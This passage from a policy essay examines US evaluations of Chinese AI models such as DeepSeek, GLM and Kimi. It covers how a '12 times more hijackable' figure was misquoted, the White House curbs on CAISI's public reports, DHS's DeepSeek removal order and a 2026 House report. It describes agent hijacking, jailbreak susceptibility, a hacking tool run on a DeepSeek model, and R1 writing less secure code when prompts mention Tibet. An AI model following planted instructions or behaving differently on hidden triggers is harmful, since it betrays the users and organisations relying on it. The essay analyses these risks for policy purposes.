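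Hartford makes uncensored models such as Dolphin, so he has a stake in open models and little sympathy for tests that reward refusals. He says so in the essay and labels his conclusions about NIST's motives as opinion.

Hartford is right that the evaluation had a political purpose. The AI Action Plan asked for it, and Lutnick presented it as proof of American leadership. But that doesn't make the measurements wrong, and Hartford disputes few of them. He accepts that DeepSeek's models are easier to jailbreak than heavily safety-trained American ones and that they sometimes repeat the Chinese government's views. His claim that they do "slightly worse on certain benchmarks" badly understates V3.1's deficit of 30 points or more on the two hacking tests.

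His account of the motive fits poorly with CAISI's later report that V4 Pro was cheaper to run than a comparable American model on most tests.

In much of the essay, Hartford also answers two claims that NIST's press release had not made, that the weights were compromised and that China was spying through downloaded models. He describes an online panic about both and ends by asking why the US government is "lying about this".

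He writes that if China had published a similar report on Llama, Meta's open model, Americans would have called it protectionism. They probably would have, and they would have been right to scrutinize the choice of tests. They could also have checked the results, as other testers have since done for several of CAISI's findings.

A reply to one of his main points came in June 2026 in *Red Lines*, a report for the think tank CNAS. Remler (2026) considers the argument that a company avoids the danger by running a Chinese model on its own machines. He accepts that no data then flows to China and that the developer cannot interfere through its API, but answers that the local copy keeps its political slant and its vulnerability to planted instructions, which is consistent with what CAISI measured. He adds that harmless uses can become sensitive, because a start-up's code can later end up in a defence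 contractor's systems. That is plausible, but it is a reason to check code from any model.

### How "12 times" lost its conditions

The hijacking figure was the easiest to repeat and to misquote. CAISI had compared one DeepSeek model with two American ones on a fixed set of simulated attacks, but later accounts applied the result to DeepSeek and American models more generally.

| Where the figure appeared | DeepSeek's side | American side |
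|---|---|---|
| NIST's press release, September 2025 | The "most secure" model, R1-0528 | Frontier models (GPT-5 and Opus 4) |
| Axios, October 2025 | The "most secure model" | "U.S. frontier models" |
| MeriTalk | The "most current" model | "evaluated U.S. models" |
| Remler, June 2026 | "DeepSeek-based agents" | "their U.S. counterparts" |

Axios kept the two most important qualifications, which MeriTalk omitted. DeepSeek's most current model in the comparison was V3.1, not R1-0528, and one of the American models CAISI evaluated, gpt-oss, was nearly as easy to hijack as R1-0528.

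Remler wrote in his executive summary that DeepSeek-based agents "are" 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions, without naming the model, date or test. The tested model, R1-0528, was then 13 months old, and DeepSeek had since released V4 Pro, for which CAISI had reported no hijacking results. A company choosing a model in June 2026 could not have learned from Remler's sentence how risky DeepSeek's current model was. If it was considering gpt-oss instead, the figure was also wrong by a factor of about nine.

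Remler argues that officials should judge Chinese models in absolute terms, but one of the findings he cites in support, the "12 times" figure, is a comparison with American models. R1-0528's own rate of about 45% would have supported his argument better.

He was more careful with CAISI's hacking scores. One of his charts shows whether each score on the Cybench puzzles came from CAISI, Concordia AI's standardised tests or the developers' own reports. Another uses the highest score available for each country at each date, whoever measured it. The available scores include some that Anthropic and xAI obtained with their own agent programs, on sets of 35 to 40 tasks. Developers' own programs tend to produce higher scores than a standard one, so this chart may exaggerate the American lead.

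Remler complained that the government's evaluations were too few and came too late. By his count, the Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, weeks or months after release. He wanted a national-security assessment within 72 hours of each release. That would help buyers who adopt a model in its first week, but it would leave testers little time to develop attacks for the new model. CAISI's own work in January 2025 had shown that a fixed set of known attacks can miss a lot.

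### The White House and CAISI's public reports

In the same month, the White House reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing. Until then, the office had been expanding. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that Google, Microsoft and xAI had signed agreements letting CAISI test their models before and after release. Commerce had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to match the AI Action Plan.

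On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that gave much of the sensitive work to other agencies. According to Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), the order told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop a classified process for measuring the hacking ability of advanced models. It also let the NSA's director decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

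A week later the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story. The officials acted amid growing concern that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally. Some people in the administration thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the pause, but told the Journal that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

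Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected on 26 June, citing the DeepSeek evaluation as an example of what the public would lose. He wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, that CAISI had published research on "significant security vulnerabilities" in DeepSeek's models so that developers and businesses could "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms". He asked them to let CAISI keep publishing "to the extent possible". "Chinese platforms" covers more than CAISI had tested by September 2025, but Budd's main point is sound, because a company can't act on a warning about a model's weakness to hijacking if the warning is classified.

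A detailed report on how a model helps with biology or hacking may also show criminals which model to use and how to get around its refusals. This argument for secrecy is weaker for the 2025 hijacking and cost results, which were mainly useful to people deciding whether to use DeepSeek.

If there was a pause, it was short or did not cover Chinese models. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 in July, followed by a joint assessment of Kimi K3 with its British counterpart and one of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had released on 14 August. These three assessments of Chinese models are the only ones of named models that NIST lists after June. In 2024, CAISI's predecessor had published joint pre-release tests of American models with the British institute. Readers of the 2026 list can compare the Chinese models with American ones where CAISI used those as references, but they get no separate public assessment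 of a new American model. This makes Hartford's complaint about one-sided testing stronger than it was in 2025.

CAISI presented its later evaluations more plainly. NIST announced the first DeepSeek evaluation under a title ending "Finds Shortcomings and Risks", and the next under the title "CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro". The GLM-5.2 assessment also left out the warning about national security.

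The office has also changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The change probably follows from an executive order by Trump that renames artificial intelligence "super intelligence". *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) describes the order's effects at NASA. The new term also appears in the office's technical work. NIST is asking for comments until February 2027 on a draft guide to evaluating "SI-Driven Uplift", meaning how much AI increases what its users can do. CAISSI continues to work with industry, and NIST describes it as the industry's main contact in the government for testing commercial systems.

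### The order to remove DeepSeek

LaHood got much of what he wanted in 2026, but from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). On 20 October the government published an order telling federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. Private companies and individuals may still use the products, according to *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (The Korea Times, 2026). The order relied on a 2018 law on the security of federal supply chains.

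DHS had signed the order on 24 July, three months before it became public. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026) sets out the terms. The order doesn't apply to national security systems, though a law passed in December 2025 had already targeted DeepSeek's use in such systems at the intelligence agencies. An agency that needs an exception has 60 days to ask for one and must give a "compelling justification". The notice does not explain how to count the 60 days, but if they began on 24 July, they ended four weeks before the notice was published.

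DHS's stated reasons had little to do with CAISI's tests. DHS said that DeepSeek's servers are in China, that Chinese law gives the security services access to them, that DeepSeek's service collects personal data, and that its iPhone app has serious flaws. It also said that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". CAISI had tested neither the app nor the service, and NIST had announced no finding of malware. According to Bot Mutiny, the order's footnotes cite DeepSeek's privacy policy, a House committee report and a security company's analysis of the app.

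These reasons hardly support extending the order to "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", since such a product may run on downloaded weights and send nothing to China. Attackers could still hijack it, however, so CAISI's results would have been most useful for this part of the order.

John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, praised the order in the committee's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026) without mentioning CAISI. He cited the committee's own 2025 investigation and promoted his No Adversarial AI Act, which would keep models from every "foreign adversary" out of federal systems, whatever their test results. Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said Beijing opposed "overstretching the concept of national security" and would protect Chinese companies' rights.

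CAISI has a more direct way to influence what agencies buy. According to NIST, CAISI signed a memorandum with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, to help evaluate models during procurement for USAi, a federal AI platform. Officials can use such tests to reject weak models, whether American or Chinese.

### The House report of November 2026

On 20 November two House committees published a joint report on American companies that build Chinese open-weight models into their products. The investigation began in April. It covered the models' origins, their training and how companies obtain them, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). The committees questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Smalley (2026) writes in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that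 these companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

Kaushik's comparison with Huawei became the report's main historical argument. In the foreword, the chairmen recall that a House committee warned about Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese supplier, in 2012. Small and rural carriers kept buying the equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen think AI models will be harder to remove, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and pass it on inside other products. The House Homeland Security Committee found that Chinese models are already in wide use but that much of this use "is hard to track". One group of its recommendations, headed "Know What Is Running", concerns information that the 2025 download counts could not supply.

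The comparison is weaker on control, because a supplier may keep servicing its network equipment after the sale, while DeepSeek can't reach a copy of its weights on someone else's server. The committees make a better argument about the next version. They report that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. A company that has built its product around a Chinese model could then face a costly change.

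The official account of Chinese AI changed considerably in 14 months. In September 2025 NIST said that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, and Lutnick said they trailed far behind. The House Homeland Security Committee later found that companies were turning to Chinese models for their cost, customisation and "near-frontier performance", and that the United States had no competitive open-weight alternative at the price the market demanded. Some of the change reflects improvements in Chinese models and a temporary fall in V4 Pro's prices. But the 2025 comparison also set V3.1 against GPT-5-mini, a closed model that is no substitute for companies that want to modify a model or run it privately.

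The committees did use the office's later work, citing findings by NIST and Anthropic on GLM-5.3, which Anthropic put about five months behind Mythos Preview in hacking. They conclude from these findings that nobody can still assume Chinese models are "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. Five months is close to six, so the change they describe is mostly in what a model that far behind can now do.

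They also describe an attack in which someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions over several days in late September and early October 2026, reportedly with a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. CAISI's jailbreak test was about this kind of misuse. The attack had nothing to do with hijacked agents or political slant, and a ban on DeepSeek in American offices would not have stopped it, since the attacker chose the model.

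The committees warn, in a finding that applies directly to evaluations like CAISI's, that the behaviour and security of Chinese models "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". CrowdStrike had found, for example, that R1 wrote less secure code when the instructions mentioned Tibet, which no standard coding benchmark would reveal. But officials could use the same warning to dismiss any good result. They could ignore the fact that GLM-5.2 resisted every public hijacking attack CAISI tried, while still quoting the "12 times" figure. CrowdStrike thought that models from other countries might have hidden triggers too, so the remedy is to run the less ordinary tests on American models as well.
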